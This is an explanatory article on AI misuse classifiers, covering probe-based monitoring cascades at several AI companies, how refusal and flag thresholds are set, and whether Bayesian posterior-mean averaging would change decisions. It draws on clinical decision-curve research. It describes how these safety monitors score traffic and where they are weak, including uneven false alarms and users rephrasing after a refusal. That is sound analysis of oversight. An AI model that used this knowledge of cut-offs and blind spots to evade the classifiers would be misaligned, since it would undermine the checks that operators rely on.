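# Posterior-mean and point-estimate harm scores in misuse classifiers: does Bayesian averaging change what is refused or flagged?

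## How a misuse classifier turns a score into a refusal or a flag

A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely a request to an AI system, or a whole exchange with it, is to be harmful under a written policy. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents, chiefly to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes a set of natural-language rules, which it calls a constitution, and generates synthetic training examples from them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

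The classifier outputs a harm score between 0 and 1, ideally interpretable as a probability of harm. The operator compares this score with a threshold and lets the exchange through if it scores below. If it scores above, the operator may refuse the request or cut off the answer, flag the exchange for staff to review later, or escalate it to a second classifier or a human reviewer for a decision.

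The harm score usually comes from the one set of fitted parameters that best matches the training data. Bayesian statisticians prefer to compute the probability of harm under every set of parameters that is plausible given the training data, then average the results. Whether averaging would change which requests are refused depends on how the classifier builds its score and how the operator picks the threshold.

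### Logits and fitted parameters

The classifier adds up evidence in logits, which are convenient for adding because they have no upper or lower limit. The logit of a probability p is its natural log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 to about 0.95 and a logit of −3 to about 0.05. The last step uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), to convert a logit z back into a harm score between 0 and 1. The function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

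A linear probe is the simplest working example. While a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The probe multiplies every activation x by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

logit = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

harm score = sigmoid(logit)

The weights and the constant are the parameters. Training searches for the values that make the scores best match the labels on a set of examples, and it returns one value for each parameter. This model is called logistic regression. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a study from OpenAI, uses this model as its baseline, fitted to the activations of a single layer.

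Probes appeal to companies because the protected model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model used as the classifier.

### Two errors and two kinds of threshold

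A classifier raises a false alarm when a benign request scores above the threshold, and it misses when a harmful request scores below it. Papers usually report the false-positive rate, the share of benign requests flagged, and the recall, the share of harmful requests caught. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also causes more false alarms.

An operator can choose the refusal threshold by comparing the damage from a miss with the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a miss does 19 times as much damage. If the probability of harm is p, and a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, refusing has an expected loss of 1−p and passing has an expected loss of 19p, so refusing is better whenever p exceeds 1/20. In general, the threshold is L_FA/(L_FA + L_miss), where L_FA and L_miss are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. This probability threshold depends only on those losses, so the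 operator can set it before seeing any traffic.

It only works if the harm score is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about 80 in 100 requests that score 0.8 are harmful.

The other way is to set a rate threshold, which starts from a quota. The operator scores a large body of benign traffic, or all traffic, and places the cut-off so that a fixed share, perhaps 1 in 1,000, scores above it. The operator chooses that share by deciding how many interruptions users will tolerate, without explicitly weighing how harmful a miss would be. Whether the cut-off lands at 0.3 or 0.997 doesn't matter, as long as the chosen share lies above it.

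Doubling every logit that a classifier produces shows how differently probability thresholds and rate thresholds behave. The doubling makes the scores far too extreme and ruins their calibration. Under a probability threshold of 0.05, a request with a logit of −2 (a probability of 0.12) is refused before the doubling, but passes afterwards, when its logit is −4 (a probability of 0.02). Under a rate threshold, the cut-off moves with the scores, so exactly the same requests end up above it. This kind of threshold depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks requests, so a new way of computing the score, including Bayesian averaging, can change decisions under a rate threshold only by changing that order.

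### One set of parameters or many

Training data never fully determine a classifier's weights, because many slightly different sets of weights fit the examples almost as well as the best one. Bayesian statistics describes these sets with a probability distribution, the posterior, which assigns higher probability to sets that fit better. The plug-in score uses only the best-fitting set. The posterior mean is the harm probability averaged over the whole distribution.

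Suppose two requests both have a logit of 3 under the best-fitting parameters, which gives each a plug-in score of 0.95. The first resembles thousands of training examples, while the second concerns an obscure laboratory technique that appeared in only a handful. Suppose also, for simplicity, that three sets of parameters fit the training data equally well. For the first request, they give logits of 2.8, 3 and 3.2, and the three probabilities average 0.95. For the second, they give logits of 0, 3 and 6, or probabilities of 0.50, 0.95 and just under 1.00, which average 0.82. An operator with a probability threshold of 0.9 would refuse both requests based on the plug-in score, but only the first based on the average.

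The second average drops because of the shape of the sigmoid. Raising the logit from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05 to the probability, while lowering it to 0 subtracts 0.45. How far the average falls depends on the request's logit variance, σ², which measures how much its logit varies across the posterior. In practice, nobody lists parameter sets one by one. MacKay's one-line formula approximates the average by shrinking the logit towards zero.

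An operator with a rate threshold cannot tell the outcome from these numbers. Other scores in the traffic will have dropped too, lowering the cut-off, so the outcome depends on whether the second request now ranks below requests it used to outrank.

### From activations to a refusal in Anthropic's system

The fullest public account of a production classifier comes from Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026. They describe a two-stage cascade that guards Claude against CBRN misuse. It grew out of *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra compute.

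The first stage is a linear probe that runs on all traffic while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is answering. It produces a logit at every token, and the system smooths these logits because a single odd token could cause a misleading spike. In training, the team averaged the logits over windows of 16 tokens. At run time, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens gradually less weight and requires storing only one number per conversation. The answer continues as long as the smoothed score stays under the first cut-off.

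Once the score rises above that cut-off, the exchange goes to the second stage, a larger classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier scores the answer in the context of the request. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the final score is above the second cut-off, the user gets a refusal.

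The system averages the logits of two different classifiers. Say the probe gives a logit of 2 (a score of 0.88) and the larger classifier gives −3 (0.05). Their weighted average is −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. Averaging the two probabilities with the same weights would have given 0.51. This differs from a posterior mean, which averages probabilities over many versions of the same classifier, because each classifier here contributes a single plug-in logit. Anthropic combined the two because their errors are fairly independent, so the pair detects more than either does alone.

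From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. The first cut-off can be low because a query that crosses it goes to the second stage instead of being refused outright.

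Anthropic's summary for a general audience describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. Harmful CBRN requests are presumably rare enough that the two figures nearly coincide, but the paper's definition is the one to use. Both accounts compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025. The paper's side-by-side comparison lists 0.073% for the last-generation system on production traffic, and 0.036% for a two-stage cascade without a probe. The final system's refusal rate is therefore in the same range as those of its immediate predecessors. Its clearer advantage is that it needs only about a fortieth of the compute that running a single large classifier on all exchanges would need.

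### Other ways to arrange the stages

Google DeepMind also pairs a probe with a language model, but it escalates a different set of requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only the user's input. The preferred probe passes the activations of one middle layer through a small neural network, forms weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. The system lets through requests that score below a lower cut-off, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model for a decision. With about 8% of requests sent to the language model, this cascade made fewer errors in testing than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

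Anthropic's probe escalates the inputs it scores highest and can never refuse by itself, whereas Google's cascade flags the highest-scoring inputs directly and escalates those with inconclusive scores. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both companies had by then deployed cascades that start with a probe. Kramár and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in Gemini.

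OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers. The first determines only whether content is related to biology, and Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of it as "a fast, topical classifier model". Only biology-related content goes on to the second classifier, which uses more compute. A high score at the first tier is therefore evidence about subject matter, and an innocent question about cell division should get one.

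OpenAI has since described its own probe in a November 2026 post by Makelov and colleagues on training activation classifiers. According to the comparison in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the probe applies a small neural network to the activations at each token, then pools the results using an attention mechanism (a weighted average whose weights depend on the content) combined with a decay. Its training labels apply to whole conversation turns.

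The Iris Cyber Probe, built by Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, is a single-stage design. It has 349,697 parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors, Reflection's Beam-501B-A23B. At every token, it compresses the 5,120 activations entering one layer to 64 features and updates a running memory of 128 numbers, so the score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token. The final step is the usual weighted sum plus a constant, passed through a sigmoid.

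For training, the team cut 52,387 recorded conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label them under a cyber policy. This produced 1,041,072 chunks, 233,735 of them labelled harmful. Labelling by chunk helps the classifier learn to switch the alert off when the model refuses a harmful request, which is hard to learn from a single label per conversation.

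Anthropic has also tried detecting misuse without a separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each of its responses and returns a brief assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. The score leads to a flag rather than a refusal because Claude has already responded. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself make errors.

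### How the operators choose their cut-offs

These papers often use the word "calibrate", but rarely in its statistical sense. When Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated their classifiers, they mean that they set a rate threshold, adjusting each cut-off until the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the first stage of an earlier cascade, they lowered the cut-off until the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing scored above it, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Both procedures use only the ranking of the scores. For the production system, they report the resulting rates, 5.5% and 0.05%, but give no rule for choosing the two cut-offs.

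Alfano and colleagues score each chunk by the highest logit of any token in it. They set thresholds without applying a sigmoid, which is possible only if the scores need not be probabilities. They first find separate reference cut-offs for user requests and the assistant's output, because benign chunks score differently in each. Then they shift both cut-offs by the same amount until at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set contain a chunk above its cut-off. They count whole conversations because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a session.

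The cut-off score is chosen to fit a fixed limit on false alarms. With 3,846 benign validation conversations, a stricter limit of 1% allows 38 false alarms, and the probe's cut-off produced exactly 38. The cut-off for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the team prompted for a whole-number score from 0 to 100, produced only 23. Many conversations had the same score, so the next lower cut-off would have exceeded the limit.

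At the 5% setting, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in held-out test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, and flagged 5.44% of the benign test conversations. At the 1% setting, it detected 65.0% of the harmful chunks and flagged 0.98% of the benign conversations. These figures all come from recorded conversations that the team scored offline.

A quota set on one body of traffic need not hold on another. Alfano and colleagues kept the cut-offs of the 5% setting fixed and measured false alarms on several kinds of benign material:

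| Benign material | Share flagged (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection | 0.56% ± 0.13 |
| Synthetic conversations from the team's own pipeline | 2.48% ± 0.70 |
| Single cybersecurity requests from CyberSecEval | 5.73% ± 0.85 |
| Deployment data | 6.93% ± 0.60 |
| Conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.64% ± 2.25 |
| Conversations from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.30% ± 8.57 |

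Ordinary programmers would rarely trigger the probe, but people whose legitimate work resembles an attack would trigger it often. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, but the difference between coding sessions and deployment data is far outside the error bars. A rate threshold fixes the average false-alarm rate on the validation mix, but not how the false alarms are distributed across users. If unfamiliar kinds of benign request tend to have both high scores and high logit variance, Bayesian averaging could change who gets some of those false alarms. None of the measurements in the table tests whether such requests tend to have both.

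Google's cut-off is a partial exception because it takes into account how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for a miss rate, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on "hard negatives", which are benign security questions that look like attacks. The researchers want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt but accept an occasional flag on a hard negative. Their validation data contain only ordinary prompts and short attack prompts, so in effect they minimise 50 × (false-alarm rate) + 5 × (miss rate).

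This resembles a cost-based probability threshold, but the weights apply to error rates that Google computes separately within each dataset, so the result depends on how common attacks are. At the best cut-off, a small shift adds as much weighted error of one kind as it removes of the other. This happens where the score is ten times as frequent among attack prompts as among ordinary ones. If half of all prompts were attacks, a request at the cut-off would have a 91% probability of being harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a made-up but more realistic figure, the probability would be about 1%. Refusing at 1% makes sense if a miss is about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, whereas the weights of 50 and 5 seem at first to treat a false alarm as worse than a miss.

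So even here the team sets the threshold by searching over the scores that one trained probe produces, rather than computing it from costs and then comparing a probability with it. The search would select the same requests if the scores changed but kept their order.

### How far the scores are from probabilities

Because rate thresholds need no calibration, developers can train in ways that damage it, and some do so for good reasons. Cunningham and colleagues discuss two exchanges that begin with the same harmless passage, but only one of which turns harmful. Standard training would push the score for the shared passage to 0.5. That is the correct forecast of how the exchange will end, but it is a problem for a classifier that can interrupt an answer midway, because nothing harmful has appeared yet. The team therefore weights each token's contribution to the training loss by the exponential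 of its own logit, so that low-scoring tokens hardly count and the probe incurs little penalty for confidently scoring the opening as harmless. The resulting score is closer to a measure of whether harm has already appeared than to the probability that the exchange is harmful.

A posterior over such a probe's parameters starts from a likelihood, the probability of the training labels given those parameters, but a loss with weights of this kind is no longer the logarithm of a likelihood. One can still define a spread of plausible parameters around the best fit and average the scores over it, but the average will have only the meaning that the individual scores had.

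The Iris Cyber Probe uses a close variant of the same loss and adds a second distortion. Its training gives harmful and benign chunks equal total weight, although benign chunks outnumber harmful ones by more than three to one. Other things being equal, a score of 0.9 then means a 90% probability of harm only in a stream where half the chunks are harmful. In a stream with one harmful chunk per thousand, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%. Subtracting a constant from every logit would correct for this, but under a rate threshold it would not change what is refused or flagged.

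Borderline cases are harder to assess. The labelling model that Alfano and colleagues used works through a fixed graph of policy questions, explores both branches when it is uncertain, and assigns a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. The team excluded chunks without a label from both the training loss and the evaluation. A middling probability would presumably be appropriate for these chunks, but the published detection rates don't measure how the probe behaves on them. Some of the remaining labels may also be wrong, since many of the flagged chunks that the team inspected in harmful conversations appeared to be harmful despite carrying a benign label.

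All three teams also report the scores of a single trained probe. Google's experiments come closest to showing how much the choice of parameters matters, because Kramár and colleagues trained every type of probe 100 times from different random starting points, and the runs differed noticeably. The team kept the run with the lowest error on validation data, which reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average compared with the median run (the median reduction was 0.003). The choice of architecture made a much larger difference, with error ranging from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best design. The best run on the test data was often considerably better than the selected one. A Bayesian could instead treat the 100 runs of each probe type as a rough sample of plausible parameters and average their outputs.

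Reflection AI reports a 93.1% detection rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The team resampled the test conversations 2,000 times while holding the model, thresholds and labels fixed, so the standard error estimates how much the rate would vary with different test conversations. A posterior describes how much the rate would vary if the probe had learned from a different million chunks, and Alfano and colleagues state that their intervals exclude this uncertainty.

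## The clinical argument for acting on the posterior mean

Doctors use prediction models much as AI companies use misuse classifiers. A logistic regression turns a patient's age, pulse and other measurements into a risk, such as the risk of dying within 30 days, and the doctor treats the patient if the risk is high enough. Most published models supply only the plug-in risk. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) argue that doctors should act on the posterior mean, because it leads to the decision with the highest expected benefit. They acknowledge that versions of this argument appear in much older papers. They also test ways of calculating the posterior mean that need little computation, and measure how much patients would gain from its use.

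### The treatment threshold

Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, gives the example of a patient whose sore throat may come from a streptococcal infection or a simple irritation. The doctor can immediately prescribe an antibiotic, which helps only if there is an infection and may cause side effects either way. The doctor gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is. In the table, the first subscript is 1 if the patient is treated, and the second is 1 if the patient has the infection. The values are made up.

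| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | u₁₁ = 0.90 | u₁₀ = 0.95 |
| No antibiotic | u₀₁ = 0.50 | u₀₀ = 1.00 |

Treating an infected patient gains 0.40, and treating an uninfected one loses 0.05. If the probability of infection is p, the expected gain from treating is

0.40p − 0.05(1−p) = 0.45p − 0.05

This is positive when p exceeds 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. In general, the doctor should treat when p exceeds

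z = (u₀₀ − u₁₀) / [(u₀₀ − u₁₀) + (u₁₁ − u₀₁)]

Pauker and Kassirer published this threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Here B/H is 8, so the threshold is 1/9.

### Why only the mean of an uncertain risk matters

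Now suppose the doctor is unsure of p. The best-fitting parameters put this patient's risk at 7%, but the posterior is wide. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace it with two equally plausible sets of parameters, which give risks of 2% and 24%. Treating has an expected gain of −0.041 if the risk is 2% and +0.058 if it is 24%. These average +0.0085, so the doctor should treat. The plug-in risk of 7% is below the threshold, so a doctor using it would not have treated.

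The mean of the two risks is 13%, and putting 13% into the formula also gives +0.0085. The two results agree because the expected gain is linear in p, so the average of the outputs equals the output at the average input. Counting patients gives the same result. The doctor should expect 13 out of 100 such patients to be infected, so treating all 100 gains 13 × 0.40 = 5.2 and loses 87 × 0.05 = 4.35, a net gain of 0.85, or 0.0085 per patient.

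Only the mean of the posterior affects the choice. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 80%, the risk is very probably below the threshold. But the mean is 12.5%, which is above it, so the doctor should treat, because the patient would gain much more from treatment if the risk were 80%.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, defend the same rule for any choice that cannot wait. In their example, a statistician must take one of two buses to catch a train. In the available data, one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, since the alternative is to flip a coin. Likewise, a doctor who treats only when the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold will leave untreated some patients who should expect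 to benefit.

### From treatment to refusal

The argument applies to a misuse classifier if "treat" becomes "refuse" and "has the disease" becomes "is harmful". Then u₁₁ − u₀₁ is the loss from a miss and u₀₀ − u₁₀ is the loss from a false alarm, so z is the usual probability threshold L_FA/(L_FA + L_miss). An operator who accepts the argument refuses a request whenever its posterior mean exceeds z.

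The argument for acting on the posterior mean also extends to rate thresholds. Suppose an operator can flag only 100 of a day's requests and all misses are equally bad. Flagging the 100 requests with the highest posterior means then maximises the expected number of harmful requests caught. The same ranking is best if the quota instead limits the number of benign requests flagged.

### Net benefit

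In the original *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a way of grading models. They start from the threshold, because it reveals how a patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer, but not below it, regards a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A false positive then cancels z/(1−z) of a true positive, which is 1/19 in this case:

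net benefit = (true positives − false positives × z/(1−z)) / number of cases

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the threshold z is 5%. A classifier that refuses 8 of the harmful requests and 38 benign ones has a net benefit of (8 − 38/19)/1,000 = 0.006. Refusing nothing has a net benefit of 0, and refusing everything has one of −0.042. A refused request with a probability of harm π adds (π − z)/(1 − z) to the numerator on average. This is again linear in π, so acting on the posterior mean also maximises expected net benefit.

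Sadatsafavi and Riley report a standardised version, which subtracts the net benefit of the better default policy (treating everyone or treating no one) and divides by the share of cases that have the outcome. The classifier above would score 0.006/0.01 = 0.6.

### What the argument assumes

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes a fixed population, in which future cases resemble the training data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, warn that otherwise both a risk estimate and its uncertainty may be unreliable. The proof also assumes that decisions don't change the population. Manski assumes that treatment has no effect on whether the patient is ill. This is a safe assumption for a throat infection, but people who want help with a weapon can rephrase their requests after a refusal.

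The argument also assumes that each case gets a single decision between two options. A doctor who can order another test or an operator who can escalate has a third option, and the value of that option depends on the spread of the posterior as well as its mean.

The utilities must be known, and they must not depend on the risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how easily the second condition fails with the example of patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. If doctors define the disease as the new clot that treatment would prevent, they count the clot in both the probability and the utility, and the usual formula can give too high a threshold. A misuse label avoids this problem as long as it records whether a request breaks the policy, because refusing the request does not change that. The loss from a miss is harder to determine, because a single L_miss has to cover requests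 for malware that might come from a curious student or a criminal group.

Maximising expected utility means ignoring how gains and losses cluster, which Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, call risk neutrality. They note that people may reasonably be more cautious about replacing standard care, because some of the losses from a premature change may be irrecoverable. Errors in a classifier's parameters also cluster, because weights that give one type of attack too low a score do so in every request of that type. The expected loss is the same as with independent errors, but the bad outcomes are much worse.

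Finally, a correct posterior requires a suitable prior (the distribution over parameter values before seeing any data) and a correct likelihood. Manski finds averaging over a prior appealing only when there is a credible basis for that prior. He prefers to judge a decision rule by its maximum regret, which is the probability of a wrong choice times the loss it causes, taken at the possible true risk where this product is largest. Plug-in rules can do well by this standard. With a threshold of 50% and data on one patient, treating everyone as if they had that patient's illness status reduces maximum regret from 1/2 to 1/16.

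His objection has some force for misuse classifiers, whose developers usually have little advance evidence about which weights are plausible. The likelihood is also doubtful for Anthropic's probe and the Iris Cyber Probe because their training losses are weighted.

### Gains in heart-attack data

Sadatsafavi and Riley tested the posterior mean on data from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of emergency treatments for heart attacks. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. In each run, they drew a small training sample, fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors, and computed the net benefit on the remaining patients at thresholds of 2%, 5% and 10%. They did 500 runs for each sample size of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients. A sample of 250 contains only about 17 deaths, or 2.5 per predictor.

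The comparison covered four priors. The flat prior treats all coefficient values as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior shrinks all coefficients mildly, including the intercept (the constant term), and needs no tuning. The log-F and Gaussian priors shrink the predictor effects but not the intercept. The user chooses the amount of shrinkage for the log-F prior, and it is estimated from the data for the Gaussian prior.

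The posterior mean had a higher net benefit than the plug-in risk in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, although one difference was within simulation noise. To make the gains easier to interpret, the researchers fitted a learning curve and estimated how many patients a plug-in model would need to do as well. These are the estimates at the 2% threshold:

| Prior | Posterior mean from 250 patients | From 500 | From 1,000 |
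|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| Log-F | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Gaussian | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

The underlying differences in standardised net benefit are small. Under the Jeffreys prior, averaging added 0.0076 with 250 patients, 0.0017 with 500 and 0.0008 with 1,000. There was little to gain at this threshold because, with 7% mortality, treating everyone is already such a good policy that even perfect predictions would add only about 0.27.

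A better prior achieves much of the same improvement without averaging. With 250 patients and a 2% threshold, switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior raised the standardised net benefit of the plug-in model from −0.019 to 0.014. Averaging then raised it to 0.021, about the same as averaging under the flat prior (0.022). Shrinkage from a prior and averaging both moderate extreme predictions, so a developer who already uses one gains less from the other. Developers of neural networks commonly use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The smallest gains from averaging in the table occurred under that prior, although at the 10% threshold its gains were among the largest.

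It is hard to say where a misuse classifier would fall on this scale. The Iris Cyber Probe's training data included over 230,000 harmful examples, which is a very large number by clinical standards, but the probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it had only about 0.7 harmful examples per parameter. A linear probe trained on the same data and the same 5,120 activations would have about 46. These ratios are imprecise because parameter counts are a crude guide for neural networks and chunks cut from the same conversation are not independent examples. Still, the clinical results suggest a negligible gain only for the linear probe.

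MacKay's formula for computing the average performed almost identically to precise numerical integration. Refitting one ordinary logistic equation to the posterior means would let a hospital keep using a single formula, but this generally lost some performance.

### A patient near the threshold

Sadatsafavi and Riley illustrate the effect on one decision with an example patient, Sam, who is 61, has just had a heart attack, and has a pulse of 100 and a systolic blood pressure of 83. They trained the models on 500 of the GUSTO-I patients, 27 of whom died. Sam's plug-in risk and posterior mean are 3.2% and 3.6% under the flat prior, 3.6% and 4.0% under both the Jeffreys and the log-F priors, and 4.4% and 4.8% under the Gaussian prior.

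With a treatment threshold of 4%, which the researchers consider plausible, averaging changes nothing under the flat or the Gaussian prior. Under the other two priors, it brings Sam's risk to the threshold, and the rounded figures are too coarse to show which side it falls on. The researchers stress that Sam's predicted risk ranges from 3.2% to 5.0% across the methods. But both extremes are plug-in risks, and the higher one comes from a standard penalised regression. The choice of penalty therefore moved Sam's risk by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for averaging.

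Averaging raised Sam's risk under every prior because it pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and Sam's was below that. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe this effect correctly in words, but their printed inequality for positive logits is reversed. When the best-fitting logit is positive, the posterior mean is lower than the plug-in score, as it was for the request about an obscure laboratory technique.

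This rule holds if the posterior of the logit is symmetric around the best fit, as it is under a normal approximation. Riley and colleagues give an example where the posterior is not symmetric. A patient who would choose a biopsy at a 5% risk of prostate cancer has a plug-in risk of 5.1% and a mean risk of 4.7%. Averaging therefore lowers a risk that is already far below 50%, and this changes the decision. The researchers measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. The refitted models gave a median risk of 4.3%, so they were not centred on the original estimate. The mean is above that median, as the sigmoid's curvature would suggest, but still below the plug-in risk.

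### A loss at high thresholds

Sadatsafavi and Riley also simulated artificial populations, in which they knew each patient's true risk. They varied the number of events per predictor (2.5, 5 or 10), the number of predictors in the true model and in the fitted one (5, 10 or 30 each), and the frequency of the outcome (5%, 15% or 30%). This gave 81 designs, which they covered in 4,500 runs. They set the thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the true risks. With 2.5 events per predictor, averaging changed the standardised net benefit by these amounts:

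| Prior | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.0223 | +0.0127 | −0.0127 |
| Jeffreys | +0.0111 | +0.0051 | −0.0090 |
| Log-F | +0.0142 | +0.0091 | −0.0053 |
| Gaussian | +0.0051 | +0.0030 | −0.0038 |

At the high threshold, the posterior mean did worse under all four priors. It still did worse with more data, but the losses were at most 0.0016 at 10 events per predictor.

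This is compatible with the proof, which shows that the posterior mean maximises expected net benefit if the true coefficients are draws from the prior and the fitted model has the right form. In the simulations, the true coefficients came from a double-exponential distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, which none of the four priors matches. The flat prior, for example, makes a coefficient of 50 as plausible as one of 0.5. In two-thirds of the designs, the fitted model also had more or fewer predictors than the true one.

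The loss probably arises because averaging corrects some predictions in the wrong direction. An overfitted model gives risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Both should move towards the average risk, which was between 5% and 30% in these populations, but averaging moves them towards 50%. For low-risk patients, either shift raises the estimate, as it should. But if the average risk is 15% and the model gives a patient an exaggerated risk of 35%, averaging raises the estimate further. Near a high threshold, this leads to unnecessary treatment.

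The differences between the priors fit this explanation. The log-F and Gaussian priors, which had the smallest losses, shrink only the predictor effects, and this pulls predictions towards the average risk before any averaging. The Jeffreys prior also pulls the intercept towards a risk of 50%, and it had the lowest net benefit at the high threshold both before and after averaging. A fully Bayesian version of the Gaussian model, which samples from the posterior instead of approximating it, did better there than any plug-in model (0.1046 against at most 0.1003). So the posterior mean can do well at high thresholds if the posterior is good enough.

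The pull towards 50% also affects the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occur divided by the number the model predicts. For an unpenalised plug-in model, this ratio is exactly 1 on the training data. With few events per predictor, averaging moved the ratio about 0.05 below 1, so the model predicted roughly 5% too many events. Sadatsafavi and Riley advise readers not to "fixate" on the ratio, because individual predictions improve. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme, moved closer to its ideal value of 1 by a similar amount.

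That advice is riskier for the operator of a misuse classifier. Harmful requests are rare, so even a 1% or 5% probability threshold may be many times the average risk, and the simulated losses occurred at thresholds high in the distribution of risks. The heart-attack data are more encouraging. Averaging still helped at the 10% threshold when the average risk was 7%, although under the flat prior it helped much less there than at lower thresholds. Before relying on the posterior mean, an operator could compare the predicted and actual numbers of harmful requests among labelled requests that the classifier has not seen and that score close to the threshold.

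## Computing the average with the Laplace approximation and MacKay's formula

The posterior mean of a logistic regression has no exact formula. The usual calculation approximates both the posterior over the weights and the average of the sigmoid, and these two approximations are inaccurate under different conditions.

### From the best fit to a logit variance

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. The University of Edinburgh's lecture note *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression* derives it step by step. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the classifier's last layer receives for request x, with a 1 added for the constant term. The logit is then w·φ(x), where w is the list of weights. Training finds the weights that minimise

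E(w) = −Σ log P(labelᵢ | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training labels. The second is weight decay, here with a prior variance of 1/λ for every weight. The weights at the minimum, w*, produce the plug-in score.

The next step is to measure how sharply E curves at w*. If E rises steeply when the weights move in some direction, the data determine them well in that direction. If E stays almost flat, many other values are plausible. The matrix H records the curvature in all directions:

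H = Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

Here pᵢ is the plug-in score of training example i, φᵢφᵢᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of that example's inputs, and λI adds λ to each diagonal entry. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but about 0.001 for a score of 0.001, so one borderline example adds about as much curvature as 250 examples that the classifier confidently scores as benign.

The approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance matrix H⁻¹. The logit of a request is a weighted sum of these weights, so it is normal too. Its mean is the plug-in logit, and its variance is

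σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

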